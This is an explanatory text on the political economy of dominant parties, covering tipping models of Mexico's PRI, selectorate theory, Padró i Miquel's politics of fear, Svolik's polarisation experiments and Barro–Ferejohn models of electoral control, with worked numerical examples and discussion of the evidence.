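So far we have taken the PRI's control of the national government for granted, but that control depended on how all the towns voted. Suppose, as an illustration, that there are 100 identical towns. Each receives 132 pesos per head if the government does not punish it and 95 if it does, so L is 37. (These amounts match estimates discussed below.) Having the opposition run the town is worth 15. If at least 51 towns elect the opposition, the PRI loses national power and can no longer punish anyone. Every town then gains a further 50 from better national government, whichever party it elected. Each town's payoffs are:

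| | PRI keeps national power | PRI loses national power |
|---|---|---|
| Town elects the PRI | 132 | 132 + 50 = 182 |
| Town elects the opposition | 95 + 15 = 110 | 132 + 15 + 50 = 197 |

If a town expects all the others to elect the PRI, it does so too, because its payoff is then 132 pesos per head rather than 110. If it expects them all to elect the opposition, it joins them, because its payoff is then 197 pesos rather than 182. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, although every town would be 65 pesos per head better off if they all elected the opposition.

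As in the backing game, no single player can change the national result, so the 50 pesos from better national government do not affect a town's decision. Fifty-one towns could defeat the PRI by switching together, so the PRI equilibrium is not a strong Nash equilibrium. But someone would have had to organise a national opposition, and according to the Hoover Institution essay, no town wanted to go first and bear the cost.

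Suppose a town thinks the PRI will lose national power with probability p. Electing the opposition brings it v for certain, but costs it L with probability 1 − p. It therefore elects the opposition if

p > 1 − v/L.

In the example, p must be above 0.59. Weingast calls this a tipping game, because voters who come to expect many other towns to defect have a reason to defect too. He thinks tipping usually takes an unusual event that almost everyone knows about, such as a financial crisis.

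The uniform-belief argument suggests how such a crisis might work. Suppose towns have slightly different private information about how many defections would bring the PRI down, and the true number is about half. A town at the cutoff then gives the PRI a 50% chance of losing, which is below the 0.59 required for defection, so the towns stay loyal. Now suppose a crisis leaves the government with less money and reduces L from 37 to 28. The required probability falls to 0.46, so all the towns defect and the PRI falls, even though the punishment would still deter any town from defecting alone, because 28 is more than 15.

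### Evidence from municipal budgets

The threat worked only if towns and states had little money of their own. Between 1947 and 1953, the central government persuaded 17 states to give up most of their taxing powers in return for a share of national revenue, and the rest followed in 1972. State taxes fell from 45% of state revenue in 1970–72 to 3% in 1981–94. Weingast argues that the PRI centralised revenue to make voters and politicians dependent on it. The change could also have had other motives, since economists often recommend that national governments collect taxes and redistribute them to poorer regions. In Mexico, the poorer states were the first to join.

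Weingast cites research by Victoria Rodríguez on towns governed by the National Action Party (PAN), a conservative opposition party. Officials delayed money that these towns were due, a practice called *tortuguismo*, from the Spanish for tortoise. Officials of PAN governments in 1983–86 also reported receiving fewer hospitals, roads and other special projects. But within a few years of electing the PAN, one of these towns, Ciudad Juárez, went from receiving about 70% of its revenue from the state to raising more than 70% itself.

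Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues also compared the funds of 1,840 of Mexico's 2,417 municipalities in 1997. They estimate that municipalities that elected the PRI received an average of 132 pesos per head. Those that elected the PAN received 95 pesos (28% less), and those that elected the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD) received 106 pesos (20% less).

Governments in competitive democracies also favour some places over others, so these gaps alone do not show that the PRI ran a punishment system. Comparing close and one-sided results is more informative. A party in a competitive system has reason to spend most where the vote is close, because money can change the result there. If the PRI was simply punishing disloyalty, it should have funded the towns that elected it and cut funds to those that did not, whatever the margin. Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues found no statistically significant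 effect of the margin. This fits their theory, but a noisy estimate could also have missed a real effect.

The PAN was strongest in richer, more urban towns, which might receive less money from any system that favoured the poor. Where the PAN held the state governorship, it too rewarded municipalities that elected it and punished those that elected the PRI, so some of the gap in funding may reflect state governments' favouritism instead of a national threat. By 1997, late in the PRI's rule, many towns had already stopped fearing the punishment. The figures are good evidence that disloyal towns received less money, but we cannot infer from them how many loyal towns would otherwise have elected the opposition.

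### Which towns defected first

In the model, a town defects on its own once v exceeds L. Economic changes in the 1980s and 1990s raised v and lowered L. Free trade raised v because access to the American market made reliable electricity and honest local government more valuable to Mexican towns. Trade and money sent home by migrants lowered L by making towns less dependent on the government. The debt crisis of the 1980s also lowered L because it left the government with less money to distribute.

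To test this, Diaz-Cayeros and colleagues studied which party governed each municipality in 1995, the only year for which they had state-level trade figures. Municipalities were more likely to have an opposition government if their state traded more with other countries, if more of their people lived in the United States, or if their local economy was growing faster. The researchers controlled for state income, literacy, how rural a municipality was, and its region. Trade, migration and state income had some of the largest effects on support for the PAN. For the PRD, which was stronger in poorer and more rural places, migration had the largest effect.

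These results fit the idea that towns defected from the PRI when they could do without its funds, but they do not rule out other effects of migration and trade. Migrants may have brought home new political ideas as well as money, and exporters may have disliked the PRI's economic policies whether or not they depended on its funds. A study that followed the same towns before and after Mexico opened to trade would be more convincing than a comparison of towns in a single year.

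### How opposition voters came to coordinate

Even if towns stopped fearing the PRI, its opponents still had to decide whom to support. The PAN and PRD had little in common except their opposition to the regime, so the PRI could win by keeping them apart.

The PRI also tried to look unbeatable, which gave it a reason to want more votes than it needed to win. Magaloni argues in *Voting for Autocracy* that the party sought huge victories and high turnout mainly to show its own politicians that they had no future outside it. The victories also discouraged ordinary voters from joining the opposition. In the example with 100 towns, huge victories would keep p low, because a narrow win would reveal that many towns were ready to leave.

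A chance to coordinate came in 1988, when Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former PRI politician, ran for president with the support of the left. The official results gave him 32.5% of the vote and the PRI's Carlos Salinas 50.7%. Magaloni is certain that the PRI committed fraud, but thinks it is impossible to establish whether it needed fraud to win. The PAN joined Cárdenas in denouncing the fraud, then backed away. In *The Game of Electoral Fraud and the Ousting of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni argues that it did so because the army was ready to confront protesters and because the official result gave the PAN enough seats to influence constitutional reforms. Most PAN voters stayed with their party because they thought helping the left would be worse than tolerating the PAN's deal with the PRI.

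In her book chapter *How Voters Choose and Mass Coordination Dilemmas*, Magaloni (2009) uses evidence on individual voters to study the elections of 1994, 1997 and 2000. In 1994, voters judged the PRI's past economic performance very badly but re-elected it because they still thought, as they had in 1988 and 1991, that it was the party most able to manage the economy in future.

This finding complicates the tragic brilliance argument, which assumes that many PRI voters preferred the opposition but voted for the PRI to protect their town's funds. If voters expected the PRI to manage the economy better, they had a reason to support it even without a threat. In the same election, one voter might have feared losing local funds and another might have distrusted untested parties, so we can't treat every PRI vote as evidence of coercion.

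Vote shares for Congress, which Brinegar, Morgenstern and Nielson (2006), in *The PRI's Choice*, report, show how the opposition's position changed:

| Year | PRI | PAN | PRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 61.4% | 17.7% | 8.3% |
| 1994 | 50.3% | 25.8% | 16.1% |
| 1997 | 39.1% | 26.6% | 25.7% |
| 2000 | 36.9% | 38.2% | 18.7% |

Between 1994 and 1997, the PRI's vote share fell by 11 points and the PRD gained almost 10. The PRI lost its majority in the lower house, but the opposition remained evenly divided. In 2000, when the PAN's Vicente Fox won the presidency, the PRI's share of the congressional vote fell by only about 2 more points. The larger change was a shift within the opposition, from the PRD to the PAN.

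The figures for 2000 include smaller parties allied with the PAN and PRD, which exaggerates the PAN's rise. If we add the Greens, its main partner, to its 1997 result, its share rose by about 8 points instead of nearly 12. The PRD and its largest partner fell by 9 or 10 points. We would expect this pattern if opposition voters had united behind the candidate most likely to beat the PRI. But we cannot tell from vote totals which individuals switched, and some voters may simply have come to prefer the PAN.

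### Crisis, reform and splits

The peso crisis began in December 1994, and the severe recession that followed left the PRI with less money for rewards and damaged its claim to be better at managing the economy. But an earlier crisis had not been enough to remove the party from power. Its congressional vote fell from 65% in 1985 to 50.4% in 1988, during the long slump that followed the 1982 debt crisis, then recovered to 61.4% in 1991.

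Brinegar and colleagues attribute the 1997 result largely to an electoral reform passed in November 1996. The reform made the electoral commission independent, guaranteed the parties free broadcasting time and gave them $264 million of public money. That was five times the total spending all parties had claimed in 1994. The PRI received the largest share, but the money helped the opposition more, because it could now run professional national campaigns for the first time. In the tipping model, such campaigns might also persuade voters in one town that voters elsewhere were ready to defect.

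The PRI passed this reform itself, which Brinegar and colleagues explain by divisions within the party. President Ernesto Zedillo wanted a more democratic system. The party's hard-liners did not, but they needed public money because they were losing access to secret presidential funds and state budgets. They also feared that Zedillo would make a deal with the opposition if they resisted too much. They therefore accepted the reform but changed it in their favour, for example by restricting joint candidacies, because the PRI had beaten a divided opposition in 1994 and would probably lose to a united one. The restriction left more of the coordinating to voters, and the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico's Political Life* criticised it as a breach of what the parties had agreed.

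The reform may have helped turn local defections into a national defeat, but it can't explain the opposition's earlier successes. The PRI suffered losses in local elections in three states on 10 November 1996, shortly before the hard-liners made their changes, and the opposition governed most large cities by the mid-1990s. A split in the PRI had also helped create the PRD, which grew out of Cárdenas's campaign.

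All these explanations are compatible with tipping, which makes the tipping model hard to test. A crisis reduces L, a fair count makes defection more likely to succeed, and a split provides a well-known challenger, but each would also have hurt the PRI in an election with no coordination problem.

The opposition won about 8% of single-member congressional districts in 1994 and nearly half in 1997, a sudden jump that the Hoover Institution essay cites as evidence of tipping. But these districts go to the candidate with the most votes, so a moderate drop in votes can lose a party many seats. The PRI's national vote fell by 11 points, a heavy loss but much smaller than the change in seats. Municipal results also changed more gradually. The opposition won about 3% of municipal races in the early 1980s, 20% after 1995 and 40% some years later.

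*Building Support From Below?* offers an explanation that better fits a gradual change. Opposition mayors and governors gain resources, publicity and experience, which help their party win later elections. Voters who see the opposition run a neighbouring town well may decide that it is worth electing, whatever they expect other towns to do. In the model, they have learned about v, not p. To distinguish this from tipping, we would need to know what voters expected to happen elsewhere, and whether a change in that expectation changed their votes while their opinion of the opposition stayed the same.

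### Backing the expected winner

Mexican ballots were at least formally secret, so in the model the PRI punishes whole towns. *A Theory of Non-Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* (Persico 2023) instead studies support that politicians can observe, such as endorsements, donations and protests, so they can punish individuals who backed the wrong side.

An incumbent and a challenger each promise benefits to every citizen. A citizen receives her full benefit only if she backed the winner. If she backed the loser, she keeps only a fraction λ of what the winner promised her. The incumbent can also impose a penalty k on the challenger's backers while the contest is still going on, even if it later loses. With α as the incumbent's promise and ω as the challenger's, a citizen's payoffs are:

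| | Incumbent survives | Challenger wins |
|---|---|---|
| Back the incumbent | α | λω |
| Back the challenger | λα − k | ω − k |

Suppose λ = 0 and k = 2, and the challenger promises a citizen 30 while the incumbent promises 8. If she is sure that the incumbent will survive, she gets 8 from backing the incumbent and −2 from backing the challenger. So she backs the incumbent, although the challenger promised her almost four times as much. Her choice is too small to affect who wins, so she cares about being on the winning side.

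This creates two equilibria over a range of circumstances, as in the backing game, and Persico uses private signals to select one. Citizens receive slightly different but very accurate information about how many people the challenger needs. Suppose both politicians promise everyone 10, with λ = 0 and k = 2 as before. A citizen is indifferent when the chance that the incumbent will survive is

(ω − k)/(ω + α) = 8/20 = 0.4.

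By the uniform-belief argument, a citizen at the cutoff thinks the incumbent's chance of survival equals the share of citizens the challenger needs. Citizens therefore back the challenger if he needs less than 40% of them, and back the incumbent if the challenger needs more. Without the penalty k, the dividing line would be 50%.

Persico, building on a result by Sákovics and Steiner, shows that citizens with very precise signals all switch at essentially the same point, even when the challenger promises some of them more than others. Anyone who switched earlier or later would knowingly be backing the losing side. That point is the average of (ω − k)/(ω + α) across all citizens, counting as zero those who never back the challenger because he promises them too little to cover the penalty.

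### Why the incumbent equalises its promises

The incumbent wants this average to be as low as possible, because the challenger can then win only against a weaker opponent. Suppose the challenger promises everyone 10 and the incumbent has an average of 10 per citizen to give. If the incumbent promises 10 to each, the dividing line is 40%, as before. If it promises 20 to half of them and nothing to the rest, the individual figures are 8/30 = 27% and 8/10 = 80%, which average about 53%. The incumbent would then lose if the challenger needs between 40% and 53% of citizens, whereas it would have survived by treating everyone equally.

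Unequal promises protect the incumbent less than equal ones because the first few pesos promised to a citizen have the most effect. Raising her promise from 0 to 10 lowers her figure by 40 percentage points, but raising it from 10 to 20 lowers it by only 13. Moving money from a favoured citizen to a neglected one therefore makes the incumbent safer. This reason for equality does not depend on fairness. It applies only to citizens whose actions can affect who governs, and the incumbent promises nothing to anyone else.

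A challenger may do better by promising some citizens more than others, because nobody will back him unless his promise more than covers the penalty. Suppose the penalty, k, is 5 and the challenger has only 6 per citizen to offer. Promising everyone 6 gives a dividing line of about 6%. Promising 13.7 to a randomly chosen 44% and nothing to the rest raises it to about 16%. A well-funded challenger who faces a small penalty promises everyone the same amount.

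Citizens also receive more if they know when a challenge is likely to succeed. Those who don't know are afraid of backing the wrong side, so a challenger would have to pay a great deal to win them over. He therefore ignores them, and the incumbent can neglect them too. Persico suggests, only as an illustration, that this might explain why tsarist Russia did more for factory workers, who lived close together, than for peasants scattered across the countryside.

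Weingast also predicts that a dominant party will spread benefits fairly evenly, except among those who defect, and Persico's argument suggests a reason. Persico's index can refer to groups as well as individuals, so each citizen in the model can represent a town. But towns in Weingast's model want the opposition to run local government, while citizens in Persico's care only about their benefits and penalties. Persico also assumes that both politicians will keep their promises, so the model does not explain why a secure incumbent would keep providing benefits.

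Persico concludes that neither politician would unilaterally give up the power to retaliate, even if every citizen wanted democracy, so the pressure for democracy has to come from citizens. Mexico's 1996 reform seems to be weak evidence against this. The PRI's own legislators voted for it, but partly because they needed money and feared being left out of a deal, and the 1997 budget figures suggest that towns electing the opposition still received less.

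## Supporters who stay loyal because they fear the successor

The PRI kept towns loyal by threatening to punish them. An incumbent can also keep supporters without threatening them, if they expect to do worse under a successor. A new leader might drop them from the group that shares the benefits of power, or might belong to a rival ethnic group and tax them more heavily. Supporters who fear this will tolerate a lot from the incumbent, who can exploit that tolerance.

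### A place in the next coalition

In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because a new leader might leave them out. The selectorate is the S people with a formal say in choosing the leader. To stay in office, the leader needs the support of a winning coalition of W of them. In a democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a one-party state it might be the party's members, with a handful of powerful officials as the winning coalition. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) work out how much a leader must spend to keep the coalition's support.

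In each period the leader has resources R, divides some among the coalition and keeps the rest. A challenger can offer to spend all of R on the people who bring him to power, but he cannot promise to keep them afterwards. Each of the S people in the selectorate gets on slightly better with some leaders than with others, and nobody knows who will suit the challenger until he is in office. He will then build a lasting coalition from the W people who suit him best. Helping him win doesn't make someone more likely to be among them, so each supporter's chance of a permanent place is W/S.

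Suppose that coalition members care only about their own payments and value a payment next period at a fraction δ of one today. If the leader spends m in total each period, a member who stays loyal gets m/W every period. If she defects, she gets R/W once and then has a W/S chance of getting m/W in each later period. She is indifferent when

m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S).

The following figures apply this formula with R = 1,000 and δ = 0.9, as an illustration:

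| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of a lasting place | Incumbent's total payment | Payment per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 101 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 110 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 182 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 182 | 18.2 |

In the first row, the challenger offers each member 100 and the incumbent pays only about 10, but members receive the 10 every period and would almost certainly receive the 100 only once. If defectors could be sure of keeping their places, the incumbent would have to pay out the whole 1,000. The incumbent's advantage therefore depends entirely on the challenger's inability to commit to keeping defectors, and a court like the one in Myerson's model would remove that advantage.

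The incumbent also benefits when members are patient. If δ falls to 0.5, the payment in the first row rises from 101 to 503, because impatient members care more about the challenger's one large payment.

Large coalitions also weaken loyalty by changing what the leader spends money on. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000 who can either divide it among the coalition or buy a public good worth $20 to every resident. Ten members would prefer the money, since each would get $100, but a hundred members would get only $10 each and so would prefer the public good. A person who loses her place in the coalition still enjoys public goods, so she has less to fear from a new leader when public goods make up most of the benefits.

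A leader therefore prefers a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, which may be why autocrats hold rigged elections in which everyone can vote. Coalition members would rather have a small selectorate, as in a monarchy or a junta. The theory also suggests that an autocrat is most vulnerable when he first takes power, while his supporters are still unsure whether he will keep them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that autocrats last about twice as long as democratic leaders on average, and that those who survive the first few years usually last a long time.

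### Many coalitions, one survivor

The incumbent stays in office in every equilibrium that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, so their theory has no counterpart to "none back" in the backing game. Its equilibria differ in who belongs to the coalition. When people's personal affinities for leaders are very small, any W members of the selectorate can form the coalition, as long as everyone expects the same people to be in it every period. With a selectorate of 10 and a coalition of three, there are 120 possible coalitions. The leader prefers the three people who like her best, because they are slightly cheaper to keep, and when affinities are large enough, the other combinations are no longer equilibria.

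The theory's assumptions exclude other equilibria. One assumption is that people whose votes could matter vote as if their own choice decided the result. Without it, everyone could stay with a leader who paid nothing. The challenger needs W backers, so if W is at least 2 and everyone else is expected to stay loyal, one defector cannot bring the challenger to power. Supporters would then be trapped, as they can be in the backing game.

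The Markov restriction also prevents the selectorate from judging a new leader by how he treats the people who brought him to power. If supporters could agree to abandon any leader who dropped his original backers, challengers' promises would become more credible, and incumbents would have to give their supporters more to keep them loyal. Even with this restriction, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not claim that their equilibrium is the only one.

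### Can anyone measure W and S?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested the theory using Polity II, a dataset that codes countries' political institutions. They measured W on a five-point scale based on the type of regime, how openly and competitively the executive is chosen, and how competitive political participation is. They measured S by how the legislature is selected. Income, growth, civil liberties and peace increased with their measure of W and decreased with their measure of S, while corruption was higher in countries with a small W and a large S.

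Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that W is correlated with democracy but distinct from it. A large coalition does not by definition include a free press or independent courts, for example, although their theory predicts that it will tend to produce them. They also controlled for how democratic each country was, and reported stronger and more consistent results with W and S than with a division into democracies and autocracies. They found that growth followed increases in W but did not lead to them.

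These replies only partly meet the objection. Researchers also use competitive elections and open recruitment to measure democracy, so once we control for democracy, it is hard to say what the remaining variation in W represents.

The theory depends on the ratio of the winning coalition's size to the selectorate's, but the scale also does not count people. A prime minister may need only half the legislators, each elected by half the voters in a district, which makes a winning coalition of about a quarter of the electorate. A five-point scale can hardly separate this from a system that requires half. The measure of S, the selectorate's size, makes the selectorate look large in a one-party state that holds legislative elections, although it may consist only of party members, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say. A defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition could be many times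 higher if only party members are counted. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues were developing new indicators, partly because later editions of Polity had stopped updating one of the variables.

Even with perfect measures, these tests would check the theory's policy predictions more than its explanation of loyalty. To test that explanation, we would need to know how often new leaders dropped the people who had helped them win.

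### The politics of fear

In selectorate theory, supporters are underpaid but still better off than people outside the coalition, who pay and get nothing in return. *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padró i Miquel 2006) explains how a leader can go further and take money from his own supporters. Padró i Miquel had in mind African rulers after independence, some of whom built huge fortunes while keeping the support of poor members of their own ethnic group.

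A country has two groups, and the leader always belongs to one of them. He loses power immediately if his group withdraws its support. No settled rules govern the succession. If the group keeps its leader, it holds power in the next period with probability p. If it removes him, that probability falls to q, because the other group may take advantage of the confusion.

The leader can give patronage, such as government jobs, to his own group alone. He cannot target taxes as precisely, because he can tax only economic activities. Each group specialises in one activity, such as growing coffee, and can switch to the other group's activity at some cost. He can therefore tax the other group more heavily than his own, but the difference cannot exceed the cost of switching.

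The leader's group keeps him if

net tax ≤ δ(p − q)(V_own − V_other).

A member's net tax is what she pays minus the value of the patronage she receives. V_own is the value of all her future income if her own group is in power next period, and V_other is its value if the other group is. The more a leader from the other group would take from her, the lower V_other is, and the more her own leader can take now.

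### A leader who takes nearly half his supporters' income

This example applies his formulas to two equal groups. Everyone earns 20 per period, switching activities costs 3, and patronage that costs x per member is worth 2√x to each member. The discount factor is 0.9. A group stays in power 90% of the time if it keeps its leader and 50% of the time if it removes him.

| Per person | Leader's group | Other group |
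|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 20 |
| Tax | 13 | 16 |
| Value of patronage | 4 | 0 |
| Left over | 11 | 4 |

If the leader's group removes him, the government collects no taxes for one period, so each member gains 9. But the group's chance of being in power next period falls by 40 percentage points. A member is 7 better off per period under a leader from her own group, and since the group in power tends to stay in power, starting the next period in power is worth 25 to her in the long run. By removing the leader she therefore loses 0.9 × 0.4 × 25 = 9, which equals her gain, so the leader cannot take any more without losing her support.

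The incumbent also spends too much on patronage. He spends 4 on each member of his group, which gives her benefits worth 4. Spending 1 would give her benefits worth 2, so the other 3 adds only 2 to her benefits. He does this because patronage makes his group willing to pay higher taxes, and he can then raise taxes on the other group as well.

How much the leader can take depends heavily on how likely his group is to keep power after removing him. If that chance were 70% instead of 50%, he could take only 4.5 from each supporter. If removing him made no difference to the group's chances, he could take nothing on balance.

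Now suppose that switching activities costs group A 5 instead of 3. A leader from group B could then tax group A more heavily, so A's members become more afraid of losing power, and their own leader can take 10.6 from them instead of 9. Group B also suffers, because a leader who can tax A more can also tax B more. B's members therefore become more afraid of A, and a leader from B can take 9.9 from them. Padró i Miquel calls this the amplification of kleptocracy.

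### Why the fear has only one equilibrium level

Supporters' fear of the successor looks self-fulfilling. They tolerate a greedy leader because they expect the next one to be greedy, and the next one can be greedy because his own supporters will be equally afraid. However, Padró i Miquel proves that the model has only one Markov equilibrium in which nobody randomises, so there is no second such equilibrium in which nobody fears the successor and all leaders behave well.

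In the example, if A's members came to believe that B's leaders would take 10 more from their own supporters, and so from A as well, A's leaders could take 5.6 more. B's members would then fear A more, but this would let B's leaders take only 3.2 more, so the expected increase of 10 would prove exaggerated. Each round of fear is smaller than the last, so only one level of greed is consistent with what both groups expect. Fear of a bad successor makes leaders greedier, but a change in expectations cannot by itself move the country to a different equilibrium.

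The proof treats each group as a single decision-maker. If members had to coordinate a revolt, they might fail to act even against a leader who took more than the limit. Padró i Miquel deliberately leaves out this problem, which he notes would only help the leader. He also warns that a version of the model with public investment may have several Markov equilibria, because leaders and supporters can respond to the existing stock of roads and schools.

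### What supporters could gain from punishing greed

If a group could commit to removing any leader who took too much, its leaders would take less and it would never have to carry out the threat. Padró i Miquel argues that without such a commitment, punishment within one group does not help. Removal is already the worst thing that can happen to a leader, and the group will not remove him for taking less than the limit because that would leave its members worse off.

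This conclusion seems too strong, because the group's own future can also be at stake. Suppose, in the example, that A's leaders take nothing on balance as long as the group has removed every greedy leader, but go back to taking 9 once it has kept one. By the formulas, each member then has a discounted total income of about 151 if the group removes a greedy leader and less than 97 if it keeps him. She would therefore support removing him even for a small theft. This works only if members believe that a single lapse would permanently ruin their group's reputation, and they might instead persuade each other to forgive the lapse and start again.

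Padró i Miquel shows that the two groups can do better still if each removes its own leader for stealing from either group. If one group fails to do so, both return to the politics of fear. When people care enough about the future, this gives all citizens the best possible outcome. In the example, everyone would end each period with 21, instead of 11 for the leader's group and 4 for the other. The Markov restriction excludes this equilibrium.

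Such an agreement requires the groups to trust each other, so leaders have a reason to destroy that trust. Padró i Miquel extends the model to include violence against the excluded group, which makes the leader's own group fear revenge if it loses power. He cites Liberia under Samuel Doe, where ordinary members of Doe's group, the Krahn, gained little from his rule but defended it because they expected retribution against all Krahn when it fell.

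### Evidence on fear of the other group

Padró i Miquel supports the theory with historical examples. When Daniel arap Moi succeeded Jomo Kenyatta in Kenya in 1978, members of Moi's Kalenjin group replaced Kikuyu throughout the state. In Ghana, every government taxed cocoa heavily except that of Kofi Busia, who came from a cocoa-growing region. These cases confirm that which group held power mattered. They are weaker evidence that supporters kept bad leaders because they feared the successor, since leaders who favour their own group might be popular with it anyway.

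Indian villages offer a more direct test, because the law reserves some village offices for members of particular groups. If an office must go to someone from group A, A's members can remove a bad leader without letting group B in. Anderson and Francois show in *Reservations and the Politics of Fear* that reservations should therefore improve government, unless the favoured group is extremely powerful or extremely weak. Their results from Indian villages fit this pattern. Reservations might also improve government simply by including disadvantaged groups, but that benefit would not obviously disappear at both extremes, so these results are better evidence for the theory than the national examples.

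### Polarised voters who tolerate manipulation

Supporters in a democracy can face a similar choice even if neither side would rob them. Voting out an incumbent who has abused his office can mean electing someone whose policies they detest. Svolik (2019) uses this dilemma in *Polarization versus Democracy* to explain why elected leaders can dismantle democracy and remain popular. He counted 197 cases between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House, an organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, downgraded a country it had considered free or partly free. Elected incumbents were responsible for 88 of them and military coups for 46.

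Svolik models the argument in *When Polarization Trumps Civic Virtue*, a draft of a later article. Voters have positions on a line from left to right and dislike policies more the further these are from their own positions. They all dislike electoral manipulation equally. An incumbent who manipulates the election gains votes dishonestly and keeps committed supporters, but loses moderate ones, for whom the challenger's policies are almost as good.

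Suppose that the policy line runs from −0.5 to 0.5, the candidates stand at −0.25 and 0.25, and voters put a weight of 2 on fair elections. If voters are spread evenly along the line, the incumbent does best with manipulation that adds 12.5 points to his lead, although he loses 6.25 of them because about 3% of voters defect. If half the voters are instead at the two ends, he manipulates twice as much, gaining 25 points and losing 12.5. Voters care as much about fair elections as before, but fewer of them are near the middle, where manipulation could make them switch. A bloc of centrists can have the opposite effect. If 7% of voters were indifferent between the two candidates' policies and the rest were spread evenly, he would do better not to manipulate at all.

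This model also has a single equilibrium. Its voters compare the two candidates without considering what other voters will do, so polarisation protects the incumbent through voters' preferences rather than through self-fulfilling expectations.

### The experiment in Venezuela

Svolik asked a representative sample of Venezuelans in late 2016 to choose between two imaginary presidential candidates to measure the trade-off. The left-wing candidate would expand the government's social programmes and the right-wing candidate would close them. Each would either appoint impartial members to the Supreme Court and the Electoral Commission or leave those bodies heavily biased towards the government, as they were at the time. The candidates' ages, children and favourite sports also varied, so that respondents could choose an undemocratic candidate without making their reason obvious.

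When both candidates promised impartial institutions, about 42% of respondents chose the right-wing candidate. That share rose by 17 percentage points when only the left-wing candidate kept the biased institutions, and fell by 13 when only the right-wing candidate kept them. Venezuelans therefore punished undemocratic proposals strongly enough to change the winner.

The punishment came mostly from moderates. Svolik fitted a statistical model to 459 responses and estimates that 29% of voters would stay with an undemocratic left-wing candidate, while 21% would prefer that candidate's policies but defect. For an undemocratic right-wing candidate, only 3% would stay and 47% would defect. A left-wing incumbent could therefore win by manipulation that made up for losing 21% of voters, while a right-wing incumbent would have to make up for losing 47%.

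The experiment probably understates voters' tolerance, since respondents lose nothing by rejecting an imaginary candidate. On the other hand, some left-wing respondents may have thought the existing court and commission were fair, in which case they were not knowingly giving up democracy for social programmes.

Results from other countries are similar. Svolik reports that in experiments in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States, undemocratic candidates lost up to 35% of the vote, but less when the candidates' policies were far apart. Among partisans in the United States, only independents who leaned towards a party defected in large enough numbers to defeat their own side's candidate. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) conclude from such an experiment and a 2017 congressional election in Montana that only a small fraction of Americans put democratic principles first when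 they vote.

An older survey bears more directly on fear of a successor. In March 1966, Gallup asked Argentines whether banning the Peronists, a party that favoured workers and redistribution, from future elections would be good or bad. The best-educated respondents were the least opposed to a ban. Svolik, who takes the example from the political scientist Robert Dahl, thinks these people probably valued democracy more than others but had more to lose from a Peronist victory.

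None of these studies separates dislike of the other side's policies from fear of mistreatment. An experiment could do so by keeping the challenger's economic policies the same and varying only whether he promised to leave the incumbent's supporters in their jobs. If the promise made those supporters more willing to punish manipulation, fear of the successor had helped keep them loyal.

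## Voters who agree on a performance standard

Svolik's voters compared what two candidates would do in future. Voters can also ignore promises and judge an incumbent on past results. They cannot force politicians to keep promises once in office, but they can re-elect only incumbents who meet a performance standard. Many standards can be equilibria, so how well the incumbent governs depends on which one voters and politicians expect.

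### From Barro to Ferejohn

In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) assumes that officeholders serve their own interests. They gain by overpaying government contractors and employees, who return part of the money as campaign contributions, business for the politician's law firm or promises of a future job. A politician who faced no elections would therefore spend more than the public wants. Voters can restrain an incumbent by re-electing him only if spending stays within a limit. They all have the same tastes, incomes and tax bills, so they agree on the limit. But they can control him only partly, because he can always overspend now and give up the next term.

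Politicians in Barro's model can serve only a limited time, so a politician in his last term has nothing to gain from pleasing voters. Voters who foresee this will not elect him to that term, which leaves him no reason to behave well in the term before it either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier term, back to his first. Barro suggests that parties could solve this problem by offering later appointments to politicians who behave well to the end.

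Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, assumes that there is no last term, which suits parties better than individual politicians. He also assumes that voters see results but not effort. Results equal the incumbent's effort multiplied by its circumstances, which it learns before deciding how hard to work. In good circumstances, it does just enough to meet the voters' standard. In bad ones, meeting the standard would take more effort than re-election is worth, so it makes no effort and loses office. Voters can't tell bad circumstances from low effort, so they remove the incumbent in either case.

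### Many possible standards

This example leaves out luck. An incumbent controls a budget of 12 a year, spends some of it on public services and keeps the rest. It values next year's income at 0.75 of this year's. Voters re-elect the incumbent if spending on public services reaches a standard S and otherwise remove it permanently.

An incumbent that meets the standard every year keeps 12 − S each time, which is worth 4(12 − S) in total. One that ignores the standard keeps 12 once. It therefore meets any standard up to 9:

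| Standard | Value of meeting it every year | Value of keeping everything once | Public spending each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 0 |

With a standard of 10, voters remove one incumbent after another, and each takes the full 12 before leaving. Asking for slightly too much is therefore much worse than asking for slightly too little. Voters who are unsure how much the incumbent values the future are safer asking for less than 9.

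Every standard in the table is an equilibrium because the challenger is identical to the incumbent and would face the same standard, which leaves voters indifferent on election day. Breaking the rule would not change how future politicians behave, since in these models they respond only to the current standard.

A standard of 4 is still an equilibrium, even though all voters would prefer a standard of 9. Barro and Ferejohn assume that voters arrive at the standard that is best for them. This assumption is fairly natural with a single voter, or many who think alike, but much less so when voters want different things.

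### When each voter wants a separate payment

Suppose the incumbent has 12 to spend on separate payments to three voters, A, B and C, and needs two votes to win. If each voter demands 3, the incumbent could afford to pay all three, but it pays only A and B and keeps the remaining 6.

C would do better to demand 2. The incumbent then meets the demands of C and one of the others, say A, for a total of 5. B now gets nothing, but can replace A by demanding 1, which brings the total down to 3. Each time, the excluded voter has a reason to undercut the others, until nobody receives anything. Ferejohn proves that voters who care only about their own share get nothing, however many of them there are, and that the incumbent makes no effort. Challengers can't help, because a challenger who promised more would face the same voters once in office and would have no reason to keep his word.

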